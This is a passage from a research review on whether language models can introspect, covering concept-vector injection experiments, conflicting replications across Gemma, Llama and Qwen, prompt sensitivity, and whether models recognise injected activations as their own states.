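Macar and colleagues tested this possibility in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They divided 500 concepts into those that Gemma-3-27B detected often and those it detected rarely, and took the direction that separates the two groups. When they replaced the often-detected concepts' values along this direction with those of the rarely detected concepts, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing everything else instead reduced it to 44.4%, so a single direction explains only part of the effect.

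They also subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference in both directions. If a vector worked by pushing the model towards "yes", the opposite vector should push it towards "no". For pairs of easily detected concepts, both directions led to detection in 23.3% of cases, which a simple push towards "yes" cannot explain.

A more complex bypass remains possible. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its report would be accurate and would depend on the altered activations without passing through any text, but the rule would not represent those activations as a state of its own. To rule out such a mechanism, researchers would have to find out how the network produces its report, because the report is equally accurate either way.

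### Replications and failures

Attempts to reproduce these results have had conflicting outcomes, sometimes on the same model. The 400 unsuccessful trials on Llama 3.1 405B used only two concepts, love and capital letters, and a trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection, named the concept and stayed coherent. Weak vectors had no visible effect, and strong ones produced strings of repeated words. Lederman and Mahowald, however, found that this model did detect injections.

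Differences in method may explain the conflicting results. The unsuccessful attempt added the vectors at layers 70 to 100 of the model's 126, following Lindsey's finding that Claude responds best about two thirds of the way through. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama's detection rate peaked at 31.7% at layer 30 and was only 4.3% at layer 70. They also counted a detection when the model named the wrong concept or none, and excluded incoherent replies. Two concepts are a small sample, since models detect some concepts far more readily than others, and the 400 trials mostly repeat the same two tests.

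The prompt affects the results as much as the choice of layer does. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found little detection when the prompt only described the procedure, with a balanced accuracy of 55%, but adding any of their documents raised it to between 79% and 94%. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, adding the document on transformers lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, because the model then reported an injection in 97% of the trials that had none.

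When results vary this much, trying many settings makes it easier to find one that works. This is less of a concern for the main result of *Latent Introspection*, which compared several documents of equal length and controlled for random vectors. But no setting works across models, and nobody can yet predict which prompt will help a particular model.

For a review published on 4 December 2026, Shiller reran existing experiments on a wide range of models to test how much of the results could be explained without introspection. Shiller also examined how correct answers relate to models' tendency to deny having mental states. Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it, but that a definite answer isn't yet possible.

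That conclusion depends partly on the assumption that we shouldn't expect current training to produce introspection. Someone who starts out thinking introspection is more likely could read the same results as signs of a weak and unreliable ability. The strongest candidates for introspection are also the hardest to check, because outsiders cannot alter the activations of Claude and other commercial models. Shiller therefore puts the burden on researchers inside the companies to show that their models differ from the open ones.

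### Affecting a report and recognising a state

The objections bear on two questions. The first is whether earlier activations can affect a later report when the text stays the same. They can, and none of the critics denies it. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the text was identical and the researchers removed the vector before asking the question, yet the average probability of "yes" differed by 39 points. Someone reading only the transcript could not have produced this difference.

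The other question is whether the model represents those activations as its own earlier states. Lederman and Mahowald tested part of this by injecting a vector into the model and asking whether a different model had been injected. At many layers, it answered "yes" as often as when they asked whether it had been injected itself. At layers where it distinguished the two, it still affirmed some odd claims during injection. In one setting, 29% of Qwen's replies affirmed that it could feel having hands, and 16% affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate of detecting injected thoughts at the same layers.

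The two researchers first took the gap in detection between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence of direct access. They withdrew this interpretation after finding that the prompt about the other model was much longer. A long prompt about the model itself lowered detection just as much. With a short prompt about another model, the gap shrank but often remained.

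Macar and colleagues reversed the roles in the conversation so that the user, rather than the assistant, was asked to detect injections. Gemma-3-27B detected fewer injections than in the normal format, but still a significant number, with no false positives. The ability to detect injections does not seem to be limited to the assistant role, although it works best there.

It is also unclear whether the model is responding to an earlier state or to its present one. Attention carries the vector's effects into the activations at the question, so the model might answer "yes" because those activations are unusual, even if they contain no information about where the disturbance began. An experimenter could test this by injecting a concept into one of three earlier messages and asking which one. If the model can detect only that its current activations are disturbed, it should be right about a third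 of the time.

Concept vectors are also a much cruder change than any that occurs in a model's normal use. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried a subtler change. They computed the first exchange with a version of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned into broadly harmful behaviour, then switched back to the original model for the question. The text again stayed the same. On average, this raised the probability of "yes" by 0.8 percentage points for the question about injection and by 11.9 for unrelated questions without a clear answer, so they do not count the increase as detection.
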